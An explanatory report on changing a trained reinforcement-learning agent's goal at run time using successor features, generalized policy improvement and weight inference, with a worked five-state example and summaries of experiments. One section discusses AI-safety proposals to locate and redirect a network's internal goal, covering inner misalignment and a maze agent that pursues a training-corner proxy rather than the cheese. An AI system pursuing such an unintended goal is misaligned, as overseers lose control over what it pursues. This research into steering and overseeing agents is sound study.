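# Changing an agent's goal at run time with successor features, generalized policy improvement and entropy-regularized policy composition

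## What it means to change an agent's goal without retraining

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in its environment in ways that collect a lot of reward, a numerical signal. Training usually rewards the same thing throughout, so the agent becomes good at that one thing. Retargeting gives a trained agent a new objective at run time without updating its learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. The overseer (the person or body entitled to set and change the objective) supplies a new description of the goal, often a short list of weights, and the agent acts on it from the next step.

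Changing an agent's goal without retraining is useful mainly because training takes so much experience. An agent typically needs the equivalent of several weeks of uninterrupted play to learn a single Atari game, according to *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020). If every new goal required that much training again, changing goals often would be impractical.

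### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual model of this setting is the Markov decision process. It has states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward for each move and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that gives later rewards less weight. If the rewards from now on are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

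A world with five states is enough to illustrate most of what follows. The agent starts at S, every move succeeds, and γ is 0.9. Two features, which are quantities recorded at each step, describe what the agent finds. The first represents food and the second represents water.

| State | Possible next states | Features on entry |
|---|---|---|
| S, the start | A, B or M | (0, 0) |
| M, a corridor | C, or back to S | (0, 0) |
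| A, a room | none, the episode ends | (1, 0) |
| B, a room | none, the episode ends | (0, 1) |
| C, a room | none, the episode ends | (0.75, 0.75) |

In the first case, only food counts, so the agent earns a reward of 1 for entering A, 0.75 for entering C and nothing for any other move. The action value of a move is the return the agent can expect if it makes that move now and follows a given policy afterwards. Computing these values is called policy evaluation. Policy improvement then builds a new policy that takes the action with the highest value in each state. Richard Bellman proved that the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

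The initial policy is a poor one that enters B from S and C from M. The first row below gives its action values. Going from S to M, for example, earns nothing at once and 0.75 one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Entering A has the highest value from S, so policy improvement switches to it. The agent should also go from M to S, but only a second evaluation shows this. Because the new policy enters A from S, going back to S is now worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.75 for entering C.

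| Policy under evaluation | S to A | S to B | S to M | M to C | M to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From S to B, from M to C | 1 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0 |
| From S to A, from M to C | 1 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| From S to A, from M to S | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

A third round changes nothing, so the last policy is optimal.

Real agents seldom have the map. Q-learning, the standard example in the survey *Predictive representations* by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), learns from experience instead. After each move, the agent shifts its stored value for that action a little toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Every update uses the reward, which is how ordinary training ties a policy to a single goal. If the overseer now wants water and no food, the stored values at S are still 1, 0 and 0.81, so the agent still walks into A and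 earns nothing, when one step into B would have earned 1.

An agent cannot work out a route's score under new preferences from its old score alone. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose route has length 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee. With a weight of −1.5 on distance and 1 on coffee, the route scores −6 + 3 = −3. A route of length 2 with no coffee would also score −3, so an agent that kept only the scores could not tell the two routes apart when its weights changed.

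An agent that has learned a model of its environment can change goals without retraining, because it can use the model to plan for any reward. However, the model must be accurate, and the agent must plan again every time the reward changes. In value iteration, a standard planning method, the work in each sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The methods in this report are intended to handle new rewards with little computation, similar to what it takes to use a stored value.

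### What the switch alters and what it leaves alone

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives the definition that most later work adopts. It fixes the states, actions, dynamics, discount and features, and lets only the reward vary. The reward for a move is a weighted sum of its features, so a weight vector w specifies the task, and changing the goal means changing w. For example, w could be (1, 0) for food, (0, 1) for water, or (1, 1) for both equally. Retargeting in the strict sense also requires that the agent's learned parameters stay the same. The paper treats the switch as a head start, after which the agent goes on learning the new task, but it judges transfer by how the agent performs when it receives w, before any further improvement.

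These conditions rule out changes to the dynamics or the discount. If somebody bricks up the door between S and A, the dynamics change, and the predictions the agent learned with the door open are wrong even if its goal is specified correctly. When food and water count equally, C gives a reward of 1.5, so with a discount of 0.9 the trip through M is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, against 1 for A or B. With a discount of 0.6, the same trip would be worth only 0.9, and the agent should stay out of the corridor. An overseer therefore cannot make the agent more patient by changing w.

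### From the successor representation to successor features

The idea that makes a cheap switch possible is more than thirty years old. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it, and showed that an agent can learn such descriptions with the same machinery that it uses to learn values. This is the successor representation. For a fixed policy, let N(s, x) be the expected discounted number of future arrivals in state x for an agent now in s:

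N(s, x) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = x) | s₀ = s ]

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If R(x) is the reward for arriving in x, the value of s is the sum over all x of N(s, x) · R(x). This formula keeps the rewards entirely in R and everything about movement in N.

The optimal food policy goes from M to S and from S to A. An agent in M arrives in S after one step and in A after two, so the row of N for M has 1 for S, 0.9 for A and 0 elsewhere. If only food counts, M is worth 0.9. If the overseer doubles the reward for food and subtracts 0.5 for every arrival in S, M is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3, which the agent can compute without learning anything new. This is the correct value of the old policy under the new reward, but a different policy might now do better. Carvalho and colleagues count this dependence on one policy among the representation's main limitations.

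The table also needs an entry for every pair of states, which is infeasible for a robot with a camera. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues proposed in 2016 and published the following year, replace the count of visits to each state with the expected discounted sum of each feature under the policy. Dayan's version is the special case with one feature per state. Using fewer features limits the rewards that w can express. In the small example, S has features (0, 0), so no choice of w can penalize the agent for returning there.

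Between the two dates, neuroscientists widely used the successor representation as a model of how animals predict and plan. In 2020, Barreto and his co-authors also credited Neville Mehta and colleagues with probably the first joint use of re-scoring and policy choice, though in that setting the agent chose one of its stored policies at the start and kept to it.

Three families of methods allow a goal change at run time. The first stores several policies with their successor features, re-scores their actions under the new reward weights w, and takes the highest-scoring action in each state, a rule called generalized policy improvement. The second trains a single policy that takes the goal as an extra input, as in *Dual Goal Representations* (2025), where the policy receives the current state and a learned encoding of the state it should reach. The third trains policies with entropy regularization,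 a bonus for randomness in the choice of action, and then combines them, typically by averaging their action values.

### Finding the goal inside a trained network

In all of these methods, the designers decide before training where the goal will go. A more ambitious proposal, widely discussed in AI safety, is for networks built without such a place. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) calls it "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the trained system contains an internal concept close to what its overseers want, such as "what the user intends", and has developed a general-purpose search process, one that looks for plans toward whatever target it receives. Researchers with good enough interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internal workings) would locate the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's target.

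If this worked, it would remove the problem of inner alignment, the risk that a system ends up pursuing a goal other than the one its training was meant to instill. It would not solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing a good target. Wentworth says this too, and adds that the scheme does not look robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

An overseer who sets the weight vector w = (0, 1) knows what the second number means because a designer defined the feature, but can specify only goals that the features express. Under the proposal, an internal search could in principle aim at anything the network has a concept for, but the overseer must know how the network encodes that concept. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) lists finding that encoding as a hard problem, separate from choosing the goal.

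The main objection is that efficient systems may contain little general search to redirect. In the comments under Wentworth's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that a model cannot evaluate 10¹⁰⁰ plans with a budget of 10¹⁵ operations. Even if it compares a million, most of the work is in selecting which million to compare, and replacing the final criterion does not change that selection. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could be run with a new objective, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, but its heuristics for judging who is winning and its endgame tables would then be useless.

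Wentworth replied that a general search can generate its own heuristics by dropping constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for example, straight-line distance becomes a usable guide to any destination. This argument is persuasive for mazes but less obviously so for chess. Shah came to accept that a system could be built this way, but still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to the domains they trained on. The objection also applies to designed goal inputs. In the five-state world, the optimal policies for food alone and for water alone both turn back at M, so neither policy's predictions for the move from S to M include room C. An agent that stores only those two policies can accept the goal "both equally" as input and still miss the best route from S.

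Editing a trained agent's activations can partly redirect it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese always lay near the top-right corner, and when it lay elsewhere the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway. About halfway through the network, the team found 11 channels out of 128 that track the cheese. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding spot in the maze. This worked less well for spots far from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have other cheese-tracking circuits that the team had not found.

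The best evidence for learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of an agent that had no built-in model of the game, and could read off the directions in which it would later push each box. The plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and altering them steered the agent. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the mechanism in a similar network. When they edited the channels for box and agent movement, the agent switched to an action they had chosen in 88% of cases. Multiplying the weights that extend plans by 1.4 allowed an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. This looks much like a general procedure,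 but the edits change the plan or its reach, not the goal. The goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be in the weights that start path segments at boxes and targets, and neither team found a separate place in the network where a different goal could be written.

A more direct test of the proposal gave worse results. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a transformer of about 5 million parameters trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, crafts tools and fights. Classifiers that read the network's activations predicted its next achievement hardly better than classifiers that saw only the game screen's contents. Adding the classifiers' learned directions to the activations did not redirect the agent, but changing its weights did. The experimenter retrained copies of the agent for 50 million steps on rewards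 such as killing cows or making torches, then transplanted the most-changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on its new task, and transplants for two goals mostly worked side by side. The experimenter interprets these weights as goal-specific reflexes, with no sign of long-range reasoning that could serve an arbitrary goal. Each transplant also requires a full round of retraining, so the method cannot give the agent a goal that no copy has been trained on.

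## Turning a new goal into a weight vector

The first step in retargeting is to find a weight vector w that reproduces the new reward. For a move from a state s to a state s′ by an action a, with features φ, this means:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The dot means to multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) suggest thinking of features as salient events that the agent may want or want to avoid. A positive weight marks an event worth seeking, a negative weight marks one worth avoiding, and a weight of zero marks one that does not matter.

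In the five-state world, w has two numbers, w₁ for food and w₂ for water. Entering A is worth w₁, entering B is worth w₂, and entering C is worth 0.75(w₁ + w₂), so the overseer cannot choose the three rewards independently. Suppose the overseer wants A, B and C to be worth 1, 0 and 2. Matching A and B requires w = (1, 0), but then C is worth 0.75 instead of 2. This goal lies outside the span of the features, so the overseer can at best find a w that still produces the right behavior.

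### Setting the weights by hand

If a designer has defined features with known meanings, the overseer can write down the weights without any data or labels. For an agent that should find food but stay dry, w = (1, −0.5) makes A worth 1, B worth −0.5 and C worth 0.375.

Most of the work goes into the features, because somebody has to build a detector for each quantity in every new environment. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues, 2023) calls this cumbersome. The weights can also imply more than the overseer meant. With (1, 1), for instance, the agent goes through the corridor to get both food and water in C. If the overseer meant that either one would be enough, no choice of w expresses that goal exactly.

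### Fitting the weights to labelled examples

An overseer who cannot put a number on each feature may still be able to score particular situations. Task inference then becomes ordinary linear regression. The overseer, or a program, labels a set of recorded moves with rewards rᵢ, and least squares finds the w with the smallest total squared error:

w = (Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φᵢrᵢ

The second sum measures how strongly each feature is associated with reward, and the first corrects for features that tend to occur together. If the overseer labels one arrival in A with 2 and one in B with 1, then w = (2, 1), which also makes C worth 2.25 although nobody labelled it. Labels for S and M would not change w, because their features are zero.

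Two labels are enough here because there are two features, the labels contain no noise and the reward lies in the feature span. Learned agents need far more. A behavioral foundation model, which is an agent pretrained without task rewards that returns a policy for any weight vector, typically uses about 50,000 labelled samples, according to *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025). Labelling them is easy if the reward is a formula that a program can apply to stored data, laborious if a person has to judge each camera image, and impossible if the stored data are proprietary and no substitute exists.

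Goals of the form "reach this state" need no labelled set. Ollivier (2025) points out in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* that the second sum then reduces to the features of the target state, so one example of that state is enough to compute w. This can also work much better than least squares. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid 50 target poses. It succeeded 50% of the time when the weight vector was the learned encoding of the pose, and 14% of the time when the weight vector came from least squares on a reward for being close to the pose.

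### Inferring the weights from rewards during interaction

Sometimes nobody can label stored data with rewards, because the reward appears only when the agent acts. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) gives direct user feedback and electricity prices as examples. The agent then has to discover its goal by trying actions, and it should lose as little reward as possible while doing so.

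Rupf and colleagues' method, OpTI-BFM, keeps a running least-squares estimate ŵ together with a record of how well the data support it:

V = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ,  ŵ = V⁻¹ Σ φᵢrᵢ

The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable before there is much data. V defines a region around ŵ, an ellipsoid, that contains the true weights with high probability. It is narrow in the directions the agent has tested and wide in the others. At each step the agent considers candidate vectors z and looks up ψ(s, z), the successor features of the policy for z from the current state s. It then acts on the candidate with the highest value of

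ψ(s, z) · ŵ + β √( ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z) )

The first term is the policy's expected return under the current estimate. The second is a bonus for policies that lead to poorly tested features, and β sets its size. The agent is optimistic in the technical sense that it acts as if the most favorable goal still compatible with the evidence were the real one. In practice, the program samples 128 candidates from the ellipsoid and takes the best.

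In the five-state world, suppose the true goal is food alone, λ is 0.1 and β is 1. In the first episode the agent happens to enter A and receives 1. Its estimate is now about (0.91, 0), but it has not yet tested water on its own. The scores from S are 1.86 for A, 3.16 for B and 2.84 for C, so in the second episode it enters B and receives nothing. The scores then become 1.86, 0.95 and 1.52, so the agent returns to A, having missed one episode's reward while learning the goal.

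Rupf and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks with three simulated bodies, a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched least squares' performance with 50,000 labels. It can also learn faster if it starts with labelled examples. It needs a reward after every step and a well-pretrained agent. If the reward is linear in the features and the successor features are exact, the total loss over n episodes grows in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors, so the loss per episode shrinks toward zero. Without those conditions, the bound on the total loss includes terms that grow at least as fast as n, and some loss may remain however long the agent explores. The proof covers a version that changes its vector only between episodes, but the version that changes it at every step learned faster in the tests.

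If the goal changes during the run, old rewards bias the estimate toward the old goal. When Rupf and colleagues gradually changed the walker's target speed, the standard method tracked it poorly. Giving older observations less weight helped, but when their weight fell too quickly, the agent never became certain enough and could settle on poor behavior.

### Where the features come from

Features can be designed by hand, but Barreto and colleagues' 2018 paper shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can also serve as features. Suppose that D earlier tasks have rewards rᵢ = φ · wᵢ, where φ is an unknown vector of d features. If the vectors wᵢ are the rows of a matrix W, the vector of all D rewards is **r** = Wφ. If d of the tasks are linearly independent, W has a left inverse W†, so φ = W†**r**. Any new reward w · φ then equals (wᵀW†)**r**, a weighted sum of the old rewards, so the old rewards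 can express every goal that the original features could.

For example, suppose one earlier task rewards food plus water, and another rewards food minus water. The goal "food only" is half of the first plus half of the second, so its weight vector is (0.5, 0.5). The agent doesn't need separate detectors for food and water. Barreto and colleagues note another advantage, which is that the successor features become ordinary action values, one for each earlier task. However, the method uses one feature per task, even where fewer would do, and the designer has to choose early tasks that span the later ones.

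A third option is to learn the features. Carvalho, Saraiva and their co-authors trained one network to produce features and another to turn a task description into w, so that the product of the features and w matched the rewards in a set of training tasks. This worked in a three-dimensional playroom with camera images, but the training was delicate because the encodings of different tasks ended up close together when errors in the predicted action values could also change the encodings. Behavioral foundation models usually learn features from recorded transitions alone, before anyone has specified a task.

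Ollivier worked out mathematically which features are best when there are no tasks to guide the choice. The analysis covered three families of goals: random rewards at every state and action, a single random target, and a handful of scattered rewards of random size and sign. The same features are best for all three. Let P hold the transition probabilities under a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + ⋯ is a version of Dayan's successor representation for that policy. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of the sum of this matrix and its counterpart for time-reversed movement. These functions vary slowly across the environment, so they capture which region is rewarding but lose fine detail. When γ is close to 0, the best features instead separate neighboring options.

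The result depends on the strong assumption that the penalty for departing from the reference policy is so large that only small departures are worthwhile. The theorem therefore identifies the features that best support small improvements on existing behavior, but a new goal may require very different behavior. Ollivier also gives no algorithm for learning these features.

A companion paper, Ollivier (2025), *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, drops this assumption and trains features for the best average performance over a chosen distribution of goals. Some distributions give strange results. For example, if the agent can reach any state and stay there, rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, and only one feature is allowed, then the best feature is nonzero at just two states. The agent compares the rewards at those two states, goes to the better one and ignores rewards everywhere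 else. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of goal distributions to avoid this.

The same paper shows that computing w by least squares is optimal on average if the reward at each state is random and independent of the reward at every other state. Few goals people care about have rewards like this. More often, a few states matter a great deal and most hardly matter.

### When the best fit gives the wrong behavior

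Least squares can produce a weight vector that sends the agent to the wrong room. This can happen with the goal from the start of this section, where rooms A, B and C are worth 1, 0 and 2. Suppose the labelled data contain 45 arrivals in A, 45 in B and 10 in C. Least squares gives w = (1.17, 0.17), which predicts rewards of 1.17, 0.17 and 1. The errors for A and B are small, and C has too few examples to affect the fit much. But A's predicted reward is higher than C's, so the agent enters A and earns 1, when the trip to C would have earned 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The vector (1, 1) has almost four times the squared error but sends the agent to C.

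More balanced data would not solve this. With equal numbers of arrivals in each room, the predictions are 1.44 for A and 1.41 for C, and the agent still chooses A.

Tu and colleagues designed their method, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), to correct such misrankings. The motivation is a bound on the lost return that depends on where the policy goes as well as on how accurately w reproduces the rewards. The method uses the same labelled data as least squares and works as follows:

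1. Split the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a set N with all the others. For goals with only a few rewarding states, G contains the states with the maximum reward. For goals that give some reward almost everywhere, it contains the top 5%.
2. Compute the least-squares vector as a starting point.
3. Adjust w by gradient descent on a loss with two parts. The first is log Σ exp(−φ · w) over G plus log Σ exp(φ · w) over N. It falls when the lowest predicted rewards in G rise and the highest in N drop. The second part, with weight λ, penalizes predictions that move away from those of least squares.
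4. Rescale w to length 1 after each adjustment, and stop after 500 adjustments.

In the example, G contains the arrivals in C. At the starting point, the first part of the loss acts almost entirely to raise the weight on water. The agent switches to C once that weight passes about 0.48 times the weight on food. With λ = 0 the two weights end up equal, while a very large λ would leave the agent in room A. Tu and colleagues found that small values of λ suit sparse rewards and large ones suit dense rewards. This λ is a separate setting from the constant of the same name in OpTI-BFM.

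They tested BLS on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and object-handling tasks with sparse rewards, using 10,000 labelled samples and five published feature-learning methods. The table gives average success rates in percent, first when the agent observes its body and surroundings as numbers, then when it sees only images.

| Features | Numbers: least squares | Numbers: BLS | Images: least squares | Images: BLS |
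|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

Every average rose, but some tasks got worse. With ICVF features, success at moving a single cube fell from 19.5% to 13.3%. With forward-backward features, success in one large maze fell from 51.5% to 45.7%.

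On dense rewards, BLS improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), a collection of simulated bodies, and on 42 of 45 humanoid motion tasks in the HumEnv benchmark. Performance dropped only slightly on the other two DMC tasks, making the walker stand and making it run. However, the count of 18 comes from averaging each task's results over four kinds of features. BLS lowered performance in 23 of the 80 individual combinations of task and features, including half of the tasks with forward-backward features. Most of these drops were small, but the score on one pointmass task with TD-JEPA features fell from 192 to 74. An overseer has one agent with one set of features, so the individual results are a better guide to what to expect than the averages.

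Giving high-reward samples exponentially more weight when calculating w is a simpler correction that provides much of the benefit. On the humanoid tasks, least squares reached 0.50 of expert performance, this weighting reached 0.61, and BLS reached 0.65. Starting BLS from the weighted result gave 0.70.

Adding features did not help least squares. In one maze, going from 50 to 500 HILP features with the same number of labels cut the success rate of least squares from 74% to 9%, while that of BLS fell only from 88% to 80%. Adjusting the vector through interaction is not automatically better than using stored labels. Two earlier methods that adjust it online, with 20 labelled episodes per task, averaged 21% and 28% on OGBench, against 35% for BLS. That comparison did not include OpTI-BFM, which also minimizes squared error and so can misrank states in the same way.

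In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the inferred vector can be far from the best one for which the agent already has a policy. Their method, ZOL, uses stored data to estimate how often the policy for a candidate vector would visit each labelled state, then adjusts the vector to raise the return implied by those visits. They report gains on several benchmarks. In Tu and colleagues' OGBench comparison, ZOL averaged 40.2%, no better than least squares at 40.8%, but it raised success from 8% to 34% on a task with several household objects.

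### What an overseer can check in the vector

Weights that a person sets over named features are the easiest to check, and weights over the rewards of earlier tasks are nearly as clear to anyone who knows those tasks. With learned features, a single weight has no fixed meaning, because the values and policies depend only on the span of the features, as Ollivier makes explicit. A designer can replace the features with linear combinations that have the same span, change w to match, and get the same behavior. For example, "food only" was (1, 0) in one description above and (0.5, 0.5) in another.

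An overseer who has fitted w to labels can check its predictions instead. The overseer computes φ · w for a sample of recorded states and sorts the results to see which states the agent will treat as best. In the three-room example, this would reveal the mistake because A ranks above C, whereas the average error would not reveal it. After BLS, only the order is informative, because the method rescales the vector and is designed to widen the gap between high and low rewards, so the predictions no longer estimate the rewards.

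Unlike the other routes, OpTI-BFM keeps a record of what the agent has not yet tested. Bagot and colleagues, who developed a similar method and tried it in a small grid world, show that this record can be easy to read. If each feature marks one region of the map, V is a count of visits to each region, apart from the constant λ. With smoother learned features, V can't be read this simply. The overseer also has to look at the vector the agent is acting on, which is often an optimistic guess rather than its estimate. In the second episode of the example, the agent headed for water while its estimate of the weight on water was zero.

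## How successor features and generalized policy improvement produce the new behavior

Once the agent has a weight vector, it can choose actions with generalized policy improvement (GPI). It uses the vector to re-score a library of policies that it learned and stored, along with their successor features, before the goal changed.

### Re-scoring a stored policy

Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s under a policy π. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … are the features of the moves from now on, each reward is the features times w, so

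Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + ⋯ ]

The weights are the same at every step and therefore come out of the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + ⋯ ] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The remaining expectation, ψ(s, a), is the vector of successor features, which depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on w. The derivation assumes that w stays fixed from now on. A goal such as "food counts until the agent has eaten once" violates this assumption unless a feature marks the first meal.

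To learn ψ, the agent uses a relation between neighboring states, known as a Bellman equation:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, π(s′)) ]

The successor features of a move are the features of that move plus the discounted successor features of the policy's next move. Ordinary action values obey the same equation with a reward in place of φ, so in principle any method that learns action values can learn ψ, as Barreto and colleagues point out. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the world is small and its map is known, a program can also solve the equation exactly by inverting a matrix.

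In the five-state world, the optimal food policy enters A from S and turns back at M. Entering A gives (1, 0) and ends the episode. Going from M to S gives nothing immediately and leads to A one step later, so its successor features are 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). Going from S to M adds another step of delay, so its successor features are (0.81, 0).

An agent without the map learns these numbers gradually. Suppose its estimate for going from M to S is (0.5, 0) and its step size is 0.1. After making the move once, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the target (0.9, 0), to (0.54, 0). This update doesn't use reward, but the old goal still matters because it determined which policy the agent is making predictions about.

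### Choosing among the stored policies

Re-scoring shows what each old policy would earn under the new goal. The agent could simply follow the best one, but GPI usually does better by making a fresh choice in every state:

π(s) = argmax over a of [ max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w ]

Here ψᵢ holds the successor features of the i-th stored policy. At run time the agent works as follows:

1. Receive w from the overseer.
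2. In the current state, look up ψᵢ(s, a) for every stored policy and every available action.
3. Multiply each of these vectors by w to get a value.
4. Take the action with the highest value, whichever policy it came from.
5. Return to step 2 in the next state, with the new w if the overseer has changed it.

With n policies, |A| actions and d features, a decision takes n × |A| × d multiplications and a search for the largest of n × |A| numbers. At S in the five-state world, with two policies, three actions and two features, that is 12 multiplications. An agent with four policies, eight actions and four features needs 128. Unlike in value iteration, the amount of computation does not depend on the number of states. When a neural network produces the successor features, running the network usually takes far more computation than the multiplications.

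Keeping old policies is worthwhile because, with successor features, evaluating them on a new task takes almost no computation once w is known. Barreto and colleagues raise the objection that the old policies may be mediocre at the new task. If the agent had to evaluate n of them from scratch, it could spend the same effort on n rounds of ordinary policy improvement and end up with a better policy.

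The commuter from the first section shows how the rule combines policies. In the version Barreto and colleagues use to explain GPI, the agent knows three routes to the office. The first goes straight to café A and then to work, the second goes through café B, and the third goes through a park to café A and then to café B. On a day when the agent wants both coffee and food, the first route scores best from home, so it sets off for café A. There it compares the routes again, and the rest of the third route now scores best. The agent therefore visits both cafés without the detour through the park, a trip that none of its stored routes makes.

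### Why the result is no worse than any stored policy

If the stored values are exact, the GPI policy earns at least as much as every policy in the library, from every state. Barreto and colleagues proved this in the paper that introduced the method, extending Bellman's theorem about a single policy. The argument compares agents that use GPI for longer and longer before settling on a stored policy. Let Qmax(s, a) be the highest value that any stored policy gives to action a in state s.

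1. Suppose the agent takes action a, arrives in s′ and makes one choice there by GPI. From then on, it follows the stored policy that gave the chosen action its high value. Its expected return is E[ r + γ max_b Qmax(s′, b) ], where r is the reward for the first move and b ranges over the actions in s′.
2. An agent that takes a and follows the stored policy πᵢ throughout earns Qᵢ(s, a) = E[ r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ]. The action πᵢ(s′) was also open to the first agent, and Qmax is at least as high as Qᵢ, so the first agent earns at least as much. This holds for every i, so one GPI choice is enough to earn at least Qmax(s, a).
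3. Now let the agent make two GPI choices before it settles. By step 2, its return after the first choice is at least the value Qmax gave to that choice. The second choice therefore cannot lower the return, and neither can a third or a fourth.
4. After k choices, the part of the return that still depends on a stored policy carries a weight of about γᵏ, which shrinks toward zero. In the limit the agent uses GPI forever, and its return is still at least Qmax(s, a).

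When the values are only estimates, the guarantee weakens by a margin that depends on the size of the errors.

This theorem adds little in ordinary training, where each new policy is at least as good as the ones before it. The maximum over the library could always come from the newest policy, so the agent could discard the others. Changing the reward breaks this ordering. The best policy for food may be the worst for water, and different policies may be better in different states.

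### The five-state example

Suppose the library contains the optimal food policy, for w = (1, 0), and the optimal water policy, for w = (0, 1). Both turn back at M. The overseer now sets w = (½, ½), which makes A and B worth 0.5 each and C worth 0.75.

| Move | ψ, food policy | ψ, water policy | Value at (½, ½) under either policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| S to B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
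| S to M | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) | 0.405 |
| M to C | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| M to S | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.45 |

If the agent starts in M, either stored policy would turn back and earn 0.45, but the GPI agent enters C and earns 0.75, the best possible. Neither stored policy ever enters C. The GPI agent can do so because each policy's successor features cover every available action, including those the policy would not take.

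From S, the same agent enters A or B and earns 0.5. Going through M to C would have earned 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the agent's shortfall from the best possible return is 0.175. The agent values the move to M at 0.405 because both stored policies would turn back there. That value is correct for the stored policies but too low for the agent itself, which would go on to C if it reached M. GPI evaluates each action as if the agent would follow a stored policy from then on, so it accounts for only one departure from that policy, and the best route here requires two in a row.

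The guarantee still holds, since the stored policies earn 0.5 from S. With positive weights, the agent misses the best route whenever the smaller weight is more than about 0.48 times the larger one. A third stored policy that goes through M to C would fix this. Likewise, without the roundabout route in its library, the commuter would never go from café A to café B, however much weight it gave to both.

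### The first experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated floor plan with four rooms. The agent started in one room and had to reach a goal in the farthest, picking up or avoiding 12 objects of three classes on the way. Reaching the goal always earned a reward of 1, while each class of object had a random reward between −1 and 1 that changed every 20,000 steps. Each set of rewards defined a task, and each run went through 250 tasks, or five million steps.

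The team compared its method with Q-learning, which started afresh on each task, and with probabilistic policy reuse. Policy reuse picks one policy per episode, favoring those that have scored well, and when it picks an old policy, it follows it for only some of the steps. Policy reuse roughly doubled the average return of Q-learning, and successor features with GPI more than doubled that of policy reuse. The team tried 27 settings for policy reuse and only nine for its own method, so tuning does not explain the gap. One version of the agent received features that marked the three classes and the goal. Other versions learned their features from the first 20 tasks and seemed to reach good performance sooner, perhaps because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent more to learn from.

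Successor features and GPI could each have contributed to this result. Successor features give the agent a sensible first estimate in every new task, even if it keeps only one policy, and GPI lets it draw on all its earlier policies. When the team turned GPI off to separate the two effects, the agent still started ahead of policy reuse but ended up at the same level, so most of the lasting gain came from GPI. The experiment was not strictly retargeting, because the agent had to estimate w from the rewards it received and trained another set of successor features in every task. It kept them all, so the library grew to 250 policies.

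The second test came closer to a pure change of goal. A simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them, for 200,000 steps each. The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, and w contained a 1 for the current target and 0 for the others. While the agent was learning one target, its performance improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. Those eight were new only as goals, because their positions were built into the features and the agent had been predicting its distance to each of them throughout training.

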